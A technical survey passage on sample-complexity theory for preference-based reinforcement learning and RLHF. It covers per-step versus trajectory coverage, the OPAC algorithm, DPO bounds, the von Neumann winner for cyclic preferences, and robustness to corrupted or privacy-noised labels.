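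For a single prompt, the exponential dependence on the reward range can be avoided if both answers in every pair come independently from the same policy, as Jia and colleagues assume, and that policy gives the best answer with probability at least 1/C. If the learner knows C, it can discard every answer that makes up less than a fraction 1/(2C) of the data. At most 2C answers remain, and each pair of them has at least roughly N/(2C²) direct comparisons. The learner then picks the answer whose lowest estimated win rate against the others is highest. The best answer has a true win rate of at least 1/2 against every other. If all the estimates are within a small δ of the truth, the chosen answer therefore beats the best one with probability at least 1/2 − 2δ, which puts its reward within about 8δ of the best. This method needs on the order of C²/ε² labels, up to logarithmic factors, with no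 dependence on κ. When C is much larger than κ, however, a bound that contains κ but is only linear in C can be better.

For linear rewards, the worst-case slope can give way to the slope of each recorded pair. Let $x_i$ be the feature difference in pair i and $\Delta_i$ its true reward difference, and weight the data covariance by the slopes:

$$\Sigma_w=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\sigma'(\Delta_i)\,x_ix_i^\top.$$

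For large N, the MLE estimates the reward difference along a feature direction u with a standard error of about $\|u\|_{\Sigma_w^{-1}}/\sqrt N$, and κ no longer appears separately. Active Preference Optimization uses estimates of the same weights to choose its questions. By the standard-error formula, estimating a difference of 10 with a standard error of 0.1 takes 2.2 million direct comparisons, but only about 51,000 if the data include nine intermediate answers, spaced 1 apart, and compare each answer with its neighbours. For neural reward models, *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) similarly recommends comparing answers whose rewards are relatively close.

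Even when comparisons are close, poor coverage can make the error grow exponentially with ρ. In *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) prove a lower bound for learners that have only n labelled pairs from the reference policy. In their construction, this policy gives one answer about $e^\rho$ times as often as each of the others, while the best regularised policy gives all the answers about equally often. The KL divergence between the best policy and the learned one is then at least of order $e^\rho/n$ for large n. With β = 0.1, a reward range of 1 gives ρ = 10 and a factor of about 22,000, although κ is only 5.1. Poor coverage affects an online learner mainly in its first batch, because the labels from that batch give it a policy with better coverage for the next one. Kim and colleagues also design a sampling method that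 uses two rounds of labels and removes the dependence on the reference policy's coverage.

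## Coverage of steps or of whole trajectories, 2023 to 2026

Offline bounds can also grow exponentially with the horizon, through the trajectory coefficient $C_{tr}$. The per-step coefficient $C_{sa}$ is often far smaller, and a small $C_{sa}$ is enough for ordinary offline reinforcement learning, where the learner sees a reward at every step. In PbRL, judges compare whole trajectories. A lower bound from 2023 seemed to show that a small $C_{sa}$ isn't enough there, but a lemma from 2025 led to bounds that contain only $C_{sa}$. Both results are correct, and they are compatible because they make different assumptions about where the data came from.

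### A dataset whose labels carry no information

Zhan and colleagues, who introduced the pessimistic algorithm FREEHAND, prove that $C_{tr}$ can be as large as $C^H$ when $C_{sa} = C$. The construction in their appendix has an infinite $C_{tr}$, but the earlier left-or-right process gives $C_{sa} = C$ and $C_{tr} = C^H$ if the behaviour policy goes left with probability $1/C$ at every step. With $C = 3$ and $H = 10$, $C_{tr}$ is 59,049.

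They then show that a learner can fail completely even when $C_{sa}$ is small and the reward is a sum over steps. Their example has one state, two actions, and rewards only in the last two steps. The dataset contains two trajectories, which differ only in those steps. One reward function gives 1 for going left at each of the two steps, and the other gives 1 for going right.

| Last two actions | Share of the data | Total if left earns 1 | Total if right earns 1 |
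|---|---|---|---|
| Right, left | 1/C | 1 | 1 |
| Left, right | 1 − 1/C | 1 | 1 |
| Left, left | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Right, right | 0 | 0 | 2 |

Both recorded trajectories earn 1 under both reward functions, so each label is equally likely to favor either trajectory. The best policy goes left twice under one reward function and right twice under the other. For C ≥ 2, each action it takes makes up at least 1/C of the data at that step, so $C_{sa} = C$. But the values of any policy under the two reward functions add up to 2, while the best policy earns 2 under either. Every learner therefore earns at least 1 less than the best policy, on average, under one of the reward functions, however many labels it has.

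For C between 1 and 2, the construction adds a second starting state, in which the data already show the best behaviour. In general, the gap is at least of order min{C − 1, 1} for every N. This lower bound is zero at C = 1, where the data match the comparator's behaviour.

Another theorem in the same paper gives a lower bound of order $\sqrt{C_{tr}/N}$ for large N and $C_{tr} \ge 2$, which matches FREEHAND's upper bound in both $C_{tr}$ and N. In its example, a fraction 1/C of the trajectories go left at every step and the rest go right at every step. The all-left trajectory earns either ½ + x or ½ − x, and all others earn ½. Only pairs with exactly one all-left trajectory give any information, and they make up at most a fraction 2/C of the pairs, so the learner can't detect an x smaller than about $\sqrt{C/N}$. However, left actions also make up a fraction 1/C of the data at each step, so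 $C_{sa}$ and $C_{tr}$ are equal here, and the theorem doesn't show that a learner needs $C_{tr}$ samples when $C_{tr}$ is much larger than $C_{sa}$.

### The change of trajectory measure lemma

Jia and colleagues proved that, under a condition on the data, $C_{sa}$ is enough. Let $f(s,a)$ be the error in an estimated per-step reward, and let $f(\tau)$ be the sum of these errors along a trajectory. If the data come from a Markov policy μ, meaning one that looks only at the current state, then for every policy π

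$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[f(\tau)^2] \;\le\; c\,H^3\,C_{sa}\;\mathbb E_{\mu}[f(\tau)^2],$$

where c is a constant. So a reward model that predicts the totals of recorded trajectories well also predicts the totals of trajectories that never appear in the data.

This is surprising because errors at different steps could cancel in the recorded trajectories and add up in others. The proof rules that out by splitting each trajectory at a state $s_h$. Under a Markov policy, the parts before and after $s_h$ are independent given $s_h$, so the variance of the total error is the sum of the variances of the two parts' errors. If the total error is nearly always close to zero, each part's error must be nearly constant given $s_h$. The error before $s_h$ is therefore close to some number $p(s_h)$, however the policy reached the state, and the error from $s_h$ onwards is close to $-p(s_h)$.

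Applying this to two neighbouring states gives

$$f(s_h,a_h)\approx p(s_{h+1})-p(s_h).$$

The remaining errors are approximately potential shaping, which doesn't affect which policy is best. Potential shaping adds the change in a potential p to the reward at each step, and over a whole trajectory these changes sum to p at the end minus p at the start. Both are zero, because there is nothing after the end or before the start.

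The approximation can fail at some steps, but these are rare in the data and at most $C_{sa}$ times as common under π as in the data. Summing their probabilities over the horizon contributes a factor of H. The small errors at the remaining steps can also add up, which contributes H² to the squared error.

The constant in the proof is 7,425. In the evenly mixed left-or-right process, where $C_{sa} = 2$ and $C_{tr} = 2^H$, the lemma improves on the simple bound with $C_{tr}$ only from H = 29 onwards. Ren and Xie use a sharper version, which they credit to Yuan and colleagues (2025):

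$$\big(\mathbb E_{\pi}[f(\tau)]\big)^2 \;\le\; H\,C_{sa}\;\mathbb E_{\mu}[f(\tau)^2].$$

It bounds the average error instead of the average squared error, and only the average error matters for a policy's value. In the same process, it is better than the bound with $C_{tr}$ when $H \ge 3$.

The sharper version has a short proof. Let $Q_h(s,a)$ be the expected error from step h onwards if the learner takes action a and then follows μ, and let $A_h(s,a)$ be $Q_h(s,a)$ minus its average over μ's actions. The expected error under π is

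$$\mathbb E_\pi[f(\tau)] = \mathbb E_\pi[Q_1(s_1,a_1)] + \sum_{h=2}^{H}\mathbb E_\pi[A_h(s_h,a_h)].$$

By Cauchy–Schwarz, its square is at most H times the sum of the H terms' mean squares under π. Each term depends on one state and one action, so its mean square under π is at most $C_{sa}$ times its mean square under μ. Under μ the terms are uncorrelated with each other and with the randomness of the transitions, so their mean squares sum to at most $\mathbb E_\mu[f(\tau)^2]$.

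### Why the two results don't conflict

No Markov policy could have produced the two-trajectory dataset. The process has only one state, so a Markov policy chooses its last two actions independently, but in the dataset the last action is always the opposite of the one before. The difference f between the two reward functions is +1 for going left and −1 for going right. On the recorded trajectories f(τ) is always 0, but on left-left it is 2, so the sharper inequality would reduce to 4 ≤ 0. The proof fails because the expected error from the last step onwards depends on the previous action as well as the state.

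If the behaviour policy instead chooses left or right independently with probability ½ at each of the two steps, $C_{sa}$ is still 2, but a quarter of the trajectories go left twice and a quarter go right twice. The two reward functions then predict opposite preferences for five in eight random pairs, so about 40 labels are enough to identify the true function with 99% probability. For general C, the true function can also be identified if the choices are independent and keep the dataset's per-step frequencies. The number of labels needed grows in proportion to C, to about 900 for C = 100.

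The number of labels also depends on how strong the correlation is. Suppose the last action repeats the previous one in only one in a thousand trajectories, and left and right are equally common at both steps. $C_{sa}$ is still 2, but identifying the reward function takes about 17,000 labels.

This explanation comes from comparing the proofs. Jia and colleagues cite FREEHAND as an example of analyses that rely on trajectory coverage, but their main text doesn't discuss the 2023 lower bound, and neither does Ren and Xie's. Zhan and colleagues had suggested that further assumptions, such as ones about the reward structure, might make per-step coverage sufficient. Their own example already has the simplest reward structure, a sum over steps, but lacks a condition on the data.

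That condition can easily fail in practice. If one doctor always goes left then right, and another always goes right then left, each follows a policy that depends only on the current step and state, but pooling their records gives exactly the two-trajectory dataset. Bounds in terms of $C_{sa}$ therefore don't automatically apply to data from several people or versions of a model.

### Consequences for preference data and DPO

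Comparisons don't reveal the absolute level of reward, so a good fit to the labels only forces f(τ) to be nearly the same constant on most recorded trajectories. Subtracting that constant makes the lemma applicable. For the maximum likelihood reward $\hat r$, Jia and colleagues bound the average error in the reward difference between trajectories from any two policies π and π′ by a quantity of order

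$$H^{3/2}\,R\,e^{2R}\sqrt{\frac{\max\{C_{sa}(\pi),C_{sa}(\pi')\}\,\log(\mathcal N/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $\mathcal N$ is the number of candidate reward functions and R the largest total reward. (The printed theorem has the size of a policy class in place of $\mathcal N$.) The factor $e^{2R}$ is the exponential dependence on the reward range, which this lemma doesn't remove.

Using this bound for the policy that is best under $\hat r$ requires coverage of that policy as well as of the optimal one. The learned policy depends on the data, so the guarantee needs all-policy coverage. For data with observed total rewards, Jia and colleagues obtain a single-policy guarantee by adding pessimism. The sharper lemma gives one for preferences too, with FREEHAND unchanged. If both trajectories in each pair come from the same Markov policy, that policy is the reference, and the reward is a sum over steps,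 then FREEHAND's coverage coefficient satisfies

$$C_r\le\sqrt{H\,C_{sa}/2}.$$

For H = 20 and $C_{sa} = 2$, this is about 4.5, compared with 1,024 for $\sqrt{C_{tr}}$. So Zhan and colleagues' algorithm already had a guarantee under per-step coverage for such data.

The lemma also applies to DPO, because the implicit reward of a Markov policy is a sum over steps:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(\tau)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\tau)}=\sum_{h=1}^H\beta\log\frac{\pi(a_h|s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a_h|s_h)},$$

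where π(τ) is the product of the policy's action probabilities. Jia and colleagues bound DPO's regularised gap by an expression of the same form, with the largest $C_{sa}$ of any policy in the class. The theorem requires deterministic transitions. With random transitions, the best regularised distribution over trajectories would give more weight to lucky outcomes, and no policy can control those.

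The theorem also assumes that every implicit reward lies between −R and R, so the ratio π(τ)/π_ref(τ) can't exceed $e^{R/\beta}$. The ratio can still be enormous when β is small, so replacing trajectory coverage with $C_{sa}$ can be a large improvement.

### OPAC

Ren and Xie's algorithm OPAC doesn't need to know the transition probabilities. In its basic version, each recorded trajectory comes with one noisy number, the outcome, whose mean is the total reward. Steps earn between 0 and 1, so totals and outcomes lie between 0 and H. OPAC starts from the policy that chooses actions uniformly at random and repeats two steps K times:

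1. Choose a value function f and a per-step reward r that minimise
$$\sum_{h=1}^H\widehat{\mathbb E}\big[f_h(s_h,\pi)-f_h(s_h,a_h)\big]+b\cdot\text{Bellman error}(f,r)+b\cdot\text{outcome error}(r).$$
Here $\widehat{\mathbb E}$ is the average over the data, $f_h(s,\pi)$ is the average of $f_h$ over the current policy's actions, and b is a large weight.
2. Multiply the probability of each action by $e^{f_h(s,a)/\eta}$, where η sets the size of the update, and rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

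The final policy picks one of the K policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it throughout.

The sum in step 1 estimates how much better the current policy is than the behaviour policy. Minimising it is a form of pessimism, since the learner evaluates its policy by the least favourable f and r that fit the data. The Bellman error measures how consistent f is with r and the recorded transitions, and the outcome error measures how well the totals of r predict the recorded outcomes. Step 2 updates each state separately, so it avoids FREEHAND's search over whole policies. But step 1 is still a joint optimisation over f and r, with another minimisation inside the Bellman error, which can be hard to solve with neural networks.

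With n trajectories and enough iterations, the gap is at most of order

$$H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}(\pi^*)}{n}}$$

up to logarithms, so OPAC needs about $H^4C_{sa}/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories. This is a single-policy guarantee. The reward class must contain the true reward, and the value-function class must be complete. Completeness means that for every policy, candidate reward and function f in the class, the class also contains the immediate reward plus the expected value of f at the next step. This is a much stronger assumption than realisability, because adding functions to a class can break it.

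Ren and Xie also prove a lower bound of order $H^2/\sqrt n$ for long horizons and $n \ge 64H^2$, in a deterministic process with one state per step, two actions and $C_{sa}\le2$. A rough calculation gives the same scaling. Suppose one action at each step is worth $\delta$ more than the other, and the outcome is either 0 or $H$, with mean equal to the total value of the actions taken. The outcome's standard deviation is then about $H/2$, so an estimate of the effect of one step's action from $n$ trajectories, with both actions equally common, has a standard error of about $H/\sqrt n$. If $\delta$ is about this size, the learner often picks the worse action at each step, and its total loss over $H$ steps is of order $H \cdot H/\sqrt n = H^2/\sqrt n$.

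If every step had its own noisy reward, the standard error in this example would be about 1/√n and the total loss H/√n, so learning from outcomes requires about H² times as many trajectories. Ren and Xie compare worst cases over all problems, where the known lower bound for per-step rewards is of order H³/ε² and using outcomes adds one factor of H. The example requires extra trajectories because the labels are noisy. If they were exact totals, a little over H trajectories would usually determine every step's effect.

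They describe the upper and lower bounds as matching in H, n and $C_{sa}$. But $C_{sa}$ is constant in the lower bound, so it doesn't show that the dependence on coverage matches. They also omit the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards from the upper bound. In the example, each of the $2^H$ combinations of better actions needs its own reward function, so this logarithm is at least of order H, and the two bounds may still differ by a power of H.

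### OPAC with preferences

For preferences, OPAC replaces the outcome error by the average log-loss on the comparisons. The judge prefers the first trajectory with probability $\sigma(\gamma(R_1-R_2))$, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the total rewards and γ measures how sensitive the judge is to differences. With n pairs and enough iterations, the gap is at most of order

$$\sqrt{1+\frac1{\alpha}}\left(H^2\sqrt{\frac{C_{sa}(\pi^*)}{n}}+\sqrt{\frac{c_0\,H\,C_{sa}(\pi^*)}{n}}\right),$$

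where α and $c_0$ are constants that depend on the comparison model over the range of possible totals. Ren and Xie conclude that preferences preserve the main dependence on H and $C_{sa}$.

That conclusion treats α as fixed while H grows. In proofs of this kind, α is usually the smallest curvature of the log-loss, which would be $\gamma^2\sigma'(\gamma H)$ here. With γ = 1, the leading factor grows exponentially with H. At H = 10, for example, α is about 1/22,000 and the leading factor is about 148. With γ = 1/H, α is about 0.2/H², so the leading factor still grows, but only in proportion to H.

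Ren and Xie's matching lower bound is for outcomes, and they don't state one for preferences. A lower bound for preferences follows from theirs if the preference probability is linear in the reward difference. A learner with outcomes can turn each one into a success or a failure, with a success probability equal to the outcome divided by H. It can then generate comparisons from these, as in Chen and colleagues' 2022 argument, so that the first trajectory wins with probability $\tfrac12+(R_1-R_2)/(2H)$. Any preference algorithm for this link therefore has a gap of at least order $H^2/\sqrt n$ on some problem. The argument doesn't directly cover the Bradley–Terry model, although the sigmoid is close to linear when γ is about 1/H.

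### When every step must succeed

All these upper bounds need the reward to be a sum over steps. Ren and Xie show what can happen when it is a product instead. Each step either succeeds or fails, and the trajectory earns 1 only if every step succeeds, as in a proof that a single mistake invalidates. Even with deterministic transitions and $C_{sa}\le2$, every learner has an expected gap of at least

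$$\frac14\big(1-n\,2^{1-H}\big)$$

on some problem. Getting the gap below 1/8 requires more than $2^{H-2}$ trajectories, which is about 262,000 for H = 20 and 268 million for H = 30.

To see why, suppose a lock opens only for one hidden sequence of H left-or-right choices, and the behaviour policy picks left or right with equal probability at each step. Every correct choice appears in half the data at its step, so $C_{sa}=2$, but only one trajectory in $2^H$ opens the lock. The others earn 0 and reveal almost nothing about the sequence. If the data recorded whether each choice was correct, a single trajectory would reveal the whole sequence.

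Preferences don't help, because the judge has no reason to prefer one failed attempt to another and chooses between them at random. In this example $C_{tr}=2^H$, so for some trajectory rewards, dependence on trajectory coverage is unavoidable even when it is exponential in $H$. The earlier $\sqrt{C_{tr}/N}$ theorem didn't establish this.

Ren and Xie also extend OPAC to some other ways of combining per-step rewards. The bound then has two extra coefficients. One measures how far two per-step rewards can differ while producing similar outcomes, and the other does the same for the targets the algorithm uses to learn values. The first coefficient is exponentially large for the lock, and it is infinite for ordinary sums if the class contains two rewards that differ only by potential shaping, so the general theorem doesn't replace the one for sums.

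### Learning online from outcomes

An online learner has no fixed dataset, so its bounds need a different measure of coverage. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* uses a per-step version of $C_{cov}$, the coverability coefficient in XPO's bound. Each round of its main algorithm has two steps:

1. Choose a value function and a per-step reward together, maximising the predicted value of the starting state minus penalties for Bellman error and outcome error. The learner is therefore optimistic.
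2. Take the policy that is greedy for this value function. For each h from 1 to H, run it for the first h steps, follow a fixed reference policy for the rest, and record the outcome.

If the total reward is at most 1, the algorithm needs about $C_{cov}H^3/\varepsilon^2$ trajectories, times the logarithm of the size of the function classes. The value-function class must again satisfy a completeness condition. The algorithm chooses the reward and the value function together because a learner that first fits a reward and then explores optimistically under it can get stuck collecting data that never correct the reward. The paper shows that such a learner can need infinitely many samples in the worst case.

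A simpler method works when transitions are deterministic. In that case, the reward of a step equals the value of the chosen action minus the value of the next state, so any value function determines a total reward for each trajectory. The learner can fit the value function directly to the outcomes, without a separate reward class or the completeness condition. The number of trajectories it needs is about $H^4/\varepsilon^2$ times a version of the coverability coefficient.

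With preference feedback, the learner compares each trajectory with one from the reference policy, and the bound has the same dependence on $C_{cov}$, H and ε. Its hidden constant depends on how sensitive the judge is. Because the reference policy is fixed, this kind of sampling can require exponentially many labels when rewards range widely.

However, outcomes can still be exponentially less informative than per-step rewards. The paper constructs two-step problems with known transitions in which each step's reward is a nonlinear function of a linear score with d features. With per-step rewards, about $d^2/\varepsilon^2$ episodes are enough. With only the total reward, every algorithm needs a number of episodes exponential in d to come within 0.1 of the best policy with probability ¾. The upper bound still holds, but $C_{cov}$ must be exponentially large in these problems. A learner that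 sees per-step rewards can use their structure to avoid the dependence on coverage, but summing the rewards can destroy that structure.

The table scales the upper bounds to a total reward of at most 1 and, for OPAC, at most 1/H per step. It omits constants, logarithmic factors and the sizes of the function classes.

| Method | Feedback | Coverage | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| FREEHAND with the sharper lemma | Preferences, known transitions | Steps of the comparator | $H\,C_{sa}/\varepsilon^2$ |
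| Jia and colleagues, reward learning only | Outcomes or preferences | Steps of every policy | $H^3C_{sa}/\varepsilon^2$ |
| OPAC | Outcomes | Steps of the comparator | $H^2C_{sa}/\varepsilon^2$ |
| *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* | Outcomes or preferences, online | Coverability | $H^3C_{cov}/\varepsilon^2$ |

### Language models

When a language model writes an answer, each token (a word or part of a word) is an action, and the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, so each state can arise in only one way. The last state and action contain the whole answer, so the per-step ratio at the last step is the ratio for the whole trajectory, and $C_{sa}=C_{tr}$. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that their bound for DPO is no improvement in this case. If the comparator makes each token of an answer 1.1 times as likely as the behaviour policy does, both coefficients are at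 least about 14,000 after 100 tokens. Their result is more useful in areas such as robotics, where the same position and speed can be reached in many ways.

The same reasoning applies to the two-trajectory dataset. If the state includes the previous action, a Markov policy can produce the data by always choosing the opposite action. But the data then contain no left action in the state "went left", so $C_{sa}$ is infinite for the policy that goes left twice. If the state contains the whole history, a Markov policy can produce any dataset, but per-step coverage is then no easier to achieve than trajectory coverage.

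A smaller state could restore the advantage only if rewards, transitions and the behaviour policy's choices all depended on the history through that state alone. The last condition is a problem for text, because a language model chooses each token using everything it has written so far.

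## Preferences that no single reward explains, 2023 to 2026

Nearly all the guarantees so far assume that every label follows a Bradley–Terry model with a single reward function. When that assumption fails, the maximum likelihood reward converges only to the closest Bradley–Terry fit, which depends on how often the dataset compares each pair. Suppose judges prefer a to b 90% of the time, b to c 80% of the time, and c to a 60% of the time. No reward function fits this cycle, because a would need a higher reward than b, b than c, and c than a. The highest fitted reward goes to a if the dataset compares each pair equally often, but to c if nearly all the comparisons are between a and c. A policy that always chooses a loses to c 60% of the time, and one that always chooses c loses to b 80% of the time.

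Combined preferences can form a cycle even when each labeller is consistent. If three labellers rank the options a-b-c, b-c-a and c-a-b, two of them prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a.

### The von Neumann winner

Without a reward, the learner needs another definition of the best policy. The usual one is the von Neumann winner, the benchmark that Chen and colleagues (2022) used for online learning. It wins at least half its comparisons, on average, against every other policy. *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), following Dudík and colleagues (2015), defines it as the equilibrium of a game in which two players each choose an answer and the judge picks the better one:

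$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;\mathbb E_{y\sim\pi,\,y'\sim\pi'}\big[\Pr(y\succ y')\big].$$

Such a policy always exists when there are finitely many answers, but it may have to randomise. In the example, each option's probability is proportional to the winning margin between the other two, which is 0.3 for a, 0.1 for b and 0.4 for c. The von Neumann winner chooses a 37.5% of the time, b 12.5% and c 50%. It wins against a with probability 0.375 × 0.5 + 0.125 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.5, and its probability of winning against b or c is also 0.5. Option c gets half the probability even though it has the lowest average win rate of the three.

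If the Bradley–Terry model holds and each answer has a fixed reward, always giving the highest-reward answer is a von Neumann winner. When outcomes are random, maximizing expected reward and finding a von Neumann winner can lead to different policies, as in the earlier 44% example.

### Finding the winner in a fixed dataset

*Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* (Ye, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) proves an offline guarantee for this target in single-step problems. Each player's objective includes a KL penalty for moving away from the reference policy. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) had shown that this penalty makes the equilibrium unique. The algorithm follows the same steps as FREEHAND, with a class $\mathcal P$ of preference functions in place of rewards. It scores each policy by its regularised win rate against the worst-case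 opponent, under the least favourable preference function that fits the data.

With probability at least 1 − δ, the policy's worst-case regularised win rate falls short of the equilibrium's by at most

$$4\sqrt{\frac{2\,C\log(|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{N}}.$$

The coefficient C measures a candidate preference function's error on comparisons between π\* and an opponent, relative to its error on the data. It is the worst case over candidates and opponents. For a million candidate functions, C = 2 and δ = 0.1, reaching a gap of 0.1 takes about 103,000 labels.

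The bound has no κ because the learner never converts probabilities into rewards. The loss is measured in win probability, but if the Bradley–Terry model holds and there is no KL penalty, it converts into a loss in reward with as small a factor as for duelling bandits.

Without the assumption that a single reward explains the preferences, the learner needs data showing how π\* fares against every opponent. Games with numerical payoffs need the same condition, called unilateral coverage. For example, suppose a dataset compares only a with b and b with c, and the first option wins 90% of the time in each comparison. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a then beats c 98.8% of the time. Without that model, a might always beat c or always lose to it. Whatever policy the learner picks, some option beats it at least 65% of the time in one of these two cases, however many labels the dataset has.

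Ye and colleagues doubt that offline data for language models can meet the condition. They measured an average KL divergence of 456 between the answers of a 7-billion-parameter model and a 2-billion-parameter model from the same family. They therefore also propose an online method, in which the second player looks for answers whose comparison with the first player's is most uncertain. The number of labels this method needs grows as 1/ε² and, up to logarithms, as the square of an eluder coefficient.

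One experiment gives some evidence that dropping the reward helps. It compared a Bradley–Terry reward model with a preference model that reads both answers together, both trained from the same 8-billion-parameter model. The preference model was right on 94.8% of reasoning comparisons, against 87.8% for the reward model, and the two were within two percentage points in the other three categories. Reading both answers together may simply make mistakes easier to spot, so the result doesn't show that the preferences were cyclic.

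Zhang, Chen and Jiang (2026), in *Beyond Pessimism*, improve the rate from 1/√N to 1/N and drop the pessimism. Their learner fits the payoffs by least squares and plays the equilibrium of the fitted game. The sum of the two players' losses is then at most of order

$$\Big(\frac1\beta+\frac1{\beta^3}\Big)\frac{C_{\text{uni}}\log(|\mathcal G|/\delta)}{N},$$

where $\mathcal G$ is the class of payoff functions and $C_{\text{uni}}$ measures unilateral coverage.

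Let E be the largest average error in the fitted payoff of any single answer against π\*. The proof shows that the learned policies' probabilities differ from the equilibrium's by at most 2E/β in total. Errors on comparisons that don't involve π\* cancel because the game is zero-sum, so an error that makes one player's deviation look better makes the other's look equally worse. The KL penalty then makes the loss quadratic in the distance between the policies, as it did for rewards. For β = 0.1, though, the factor in brackets is about 1,000, so the faster rate helps only when the target gap is far smaller than β. Zhang and colleagues also give a self-play algorithm that approximates the equilibrium, with an extra error that shrinks as one over the square root of the number of iterations.

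Both offline results concern single-step problems. For sequential problems, Wang and colleagues give an online algorithm that learns the von Neumann winner over trajectories when the transitions are unknown. It keeps a confidence set of transition and preference models and plays the most optimistic winner. Ye and colleagues' proof should also hold for recorded trajectories if the learner knows the transition probabilities, because the proof uses only average preferences between policies. C would then measure coverage of pairs of whole trajectories.

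### Corrupted labels

A dataset may also contain labels that follow no preference at all, through carelessness or sabotage. *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who inspects the dataset and changes up to a fraction α of it, with access to the trajectories as well as the labels. The clean labels still follow the Bradley–Terry model.

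More data can't remove the resulting error. If a beats b with probability 1/2 + α, the attacker can flip enough labels to make the two look equal, and can do the same if b beats a by that margin. The reward difference is about 4α, so every learner loses at least about 2α in one of the two cases. Poor coverage makes this worse. If only 5% of the comparisons involve the pair that matters, an attacker who controls 1% of the dataset can flip a fifth of that pair's labels. A 70% preference in either direction then looks like a tie, and the unavoidable loss is about 0.42.

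The method first fits a linear reward by trimmed maximum likelihood, alternating between fitting the reward and discarding the fraction α of labels that are least likely under the current fit. It then builds a confidence set around the estimate and looks for a pessimistic policy by repeatedly calling an offline learner that is robust to corrupted data. Mandal and colleagues prove three bounds for linear Markov decision processes with H steps and unknown transitions. The table shows only how these bounds depend on α when α is small.

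| Coverage | Error | α = 1% | α = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every feature direction | $\alpha\,e^{\sqrt{\log(1/\alpha)}}$ | 0.086 | 0.0021 |
| Bounded relative condition number | $\alpha^{1/4}$ | 0.32 | 0.1 |
| Bounded generalised coverage ratio | $\sqrt\alpha$ | 0.1 | 0.01 |

The guarantees in the lower two rows need a weaker assumption than coverage of every direction. The method for the $\alpha^{1/4}$ rate estimates slopes from values alone, which takes on the order of $H^{3/2}d^5/\alpha^3$ calls to the offline learner, or about 3 trillion for H = d = 10 and α = 1%. For the √α rate, Mandal and colleagues built an offline learner that also returns the slope, so the number of calls grows only as 1/α.

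These rates are multiplied by large factors. For the √α bound, the factors are $H^2d^{3/2}$, κ and a coverage coefficient. When H = d = 10, $H^2d^{3/2}$ is about 3,200, while total rewards can differ by at most 63. Even without κ and the coverage coefficient, the bound is below 63 only if fewer than one comparison in 2,500 is corrupt.

Noise added to protect privacy is more benign. Suppose each labeller reports the true preference with probability p = 75% and the opposite otherwise, so that no single report reveals much. The learner knows p and can correct for the noise, but needs about four times as many labels for pairs that are close in reward. If an attacker changes a fraction α of the labels before this noise is added, the corrected win rate shifts by at most α. If the attacker changes the same fraction afterwards, it can shift by α/(2p − 1), which is 2α here, because the correction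 also magnifies the attack. Latham and Moharrami (2026) note in *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles* that Zhou and colleagues (2025) analyse privacy and robustness together for offline RLHF.

### Several labellers

Even when each labeller follows the Bradley–Terry model, pooling labels from people who disagree can favour the answer with the lower average reward. Suppose 60% of labellers give answer A a reward 3 higher than answer B, and the other 40% give B a reward 10 higher than A. B's average reward is 2.2 higher, but A wins 57% of the pooled comparisons. A reward difference of 10 produces hardly more wins than a difference of 3, so the pooled labels mostly reflect how many labellers prefer each answer.

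If the dataset records who gave each label, the learner can fit one reward per labeller and combine them. With 100 labellers and 1,000 features, it has to estimate 100,000 parameters. Zhong and colleagues (2024) and Park and colleagues (2024) assume that all the rewards depend on a few shared features, which the learner estimates from everyone's labels. With five shared features, it has to estimate only about 5,500 parameters.

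The learner must also choose how to combine the labellers' rewards. The unknown constant in each labeller's reward doesn't change which policy maximises the sum, but it can change which policy maximises the reward of the worst-off labeller, so the second objective requires a common baseline, such as the reference policy. The sum still depends on the scale of each reward. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a careful labeller has larger reward differences than a careless one with the same tastes, so the sum gives careful labellers more weight.

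Nika, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback*, keep each agent's reward separate. The n agents act in the same environment, and every pair of trajectories comes with one label per agent. The aim is a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. They measure failure by the Nash gap, the sum of what each agent could gain by such a change. If the data cover every feature direction, the gap is nearly proportional to nα, plus a term of order n/√N. If the data cover only an equilibrium and deviations from it by a single agent, √α replaces α.

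These bounds hold for sequential problems with linear rewards and transitions, but the algorithms that achieve them are intractable. A third algorithm runs in quasi-polynomial time and keeps the √α rate, but it finds only a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which the agents may coordinate their actions and none gains by deciding in advance to choose its own actions instead.

### One criterion as a constraint

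Instead of combining two rewards, a developer can maximise one and set a minimum for the other. Latham and Moharrami study this for single-step problems. Each recorded pair of answers has one label from a target population and one from a protected group, and both follow Bradley–Terry models with linear rewards $r_1$ and $r_2$. The learner has to solve

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb E_\pi[r_1]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb E_\pi[r_2]\ge J_{\min}.$$

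Preferences don't determine the absolute level of $r_2$, so $J_{\min}$ is meaningless unless someone calibrates the scale. Latham and Moharrami point out that requiring an improvement over the reference policy avoids this problem, although it is a different constraint.

Their algorithm works as follows:

1. Fit $\hat r_1$ and $\hat r_2$ by maximum likelihood.
2. For a multiplier λ ≥ 0, compute the best regularised policy for the combined reward $\hat r_1+\lambda\hat r_2$, which has the same closed form as in the derivation of DPO.
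3. Raise λ if the policy's estimated $r_2$ is below $J_{\min}$, lower it otherwise, and repeat T times.

Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ bound the errors of the two fitted rewards on any answer, and let M be an upper limit on λ. With high probability, the policy misses the required minimum by at most $e_2$ plus a term of order 1/T, and its objective falls short of the constrained optimum by at most

$$\min\Big\{2e_1,\frac{e_1^2}{2\beta}\Big\}+M\,e_2.$$

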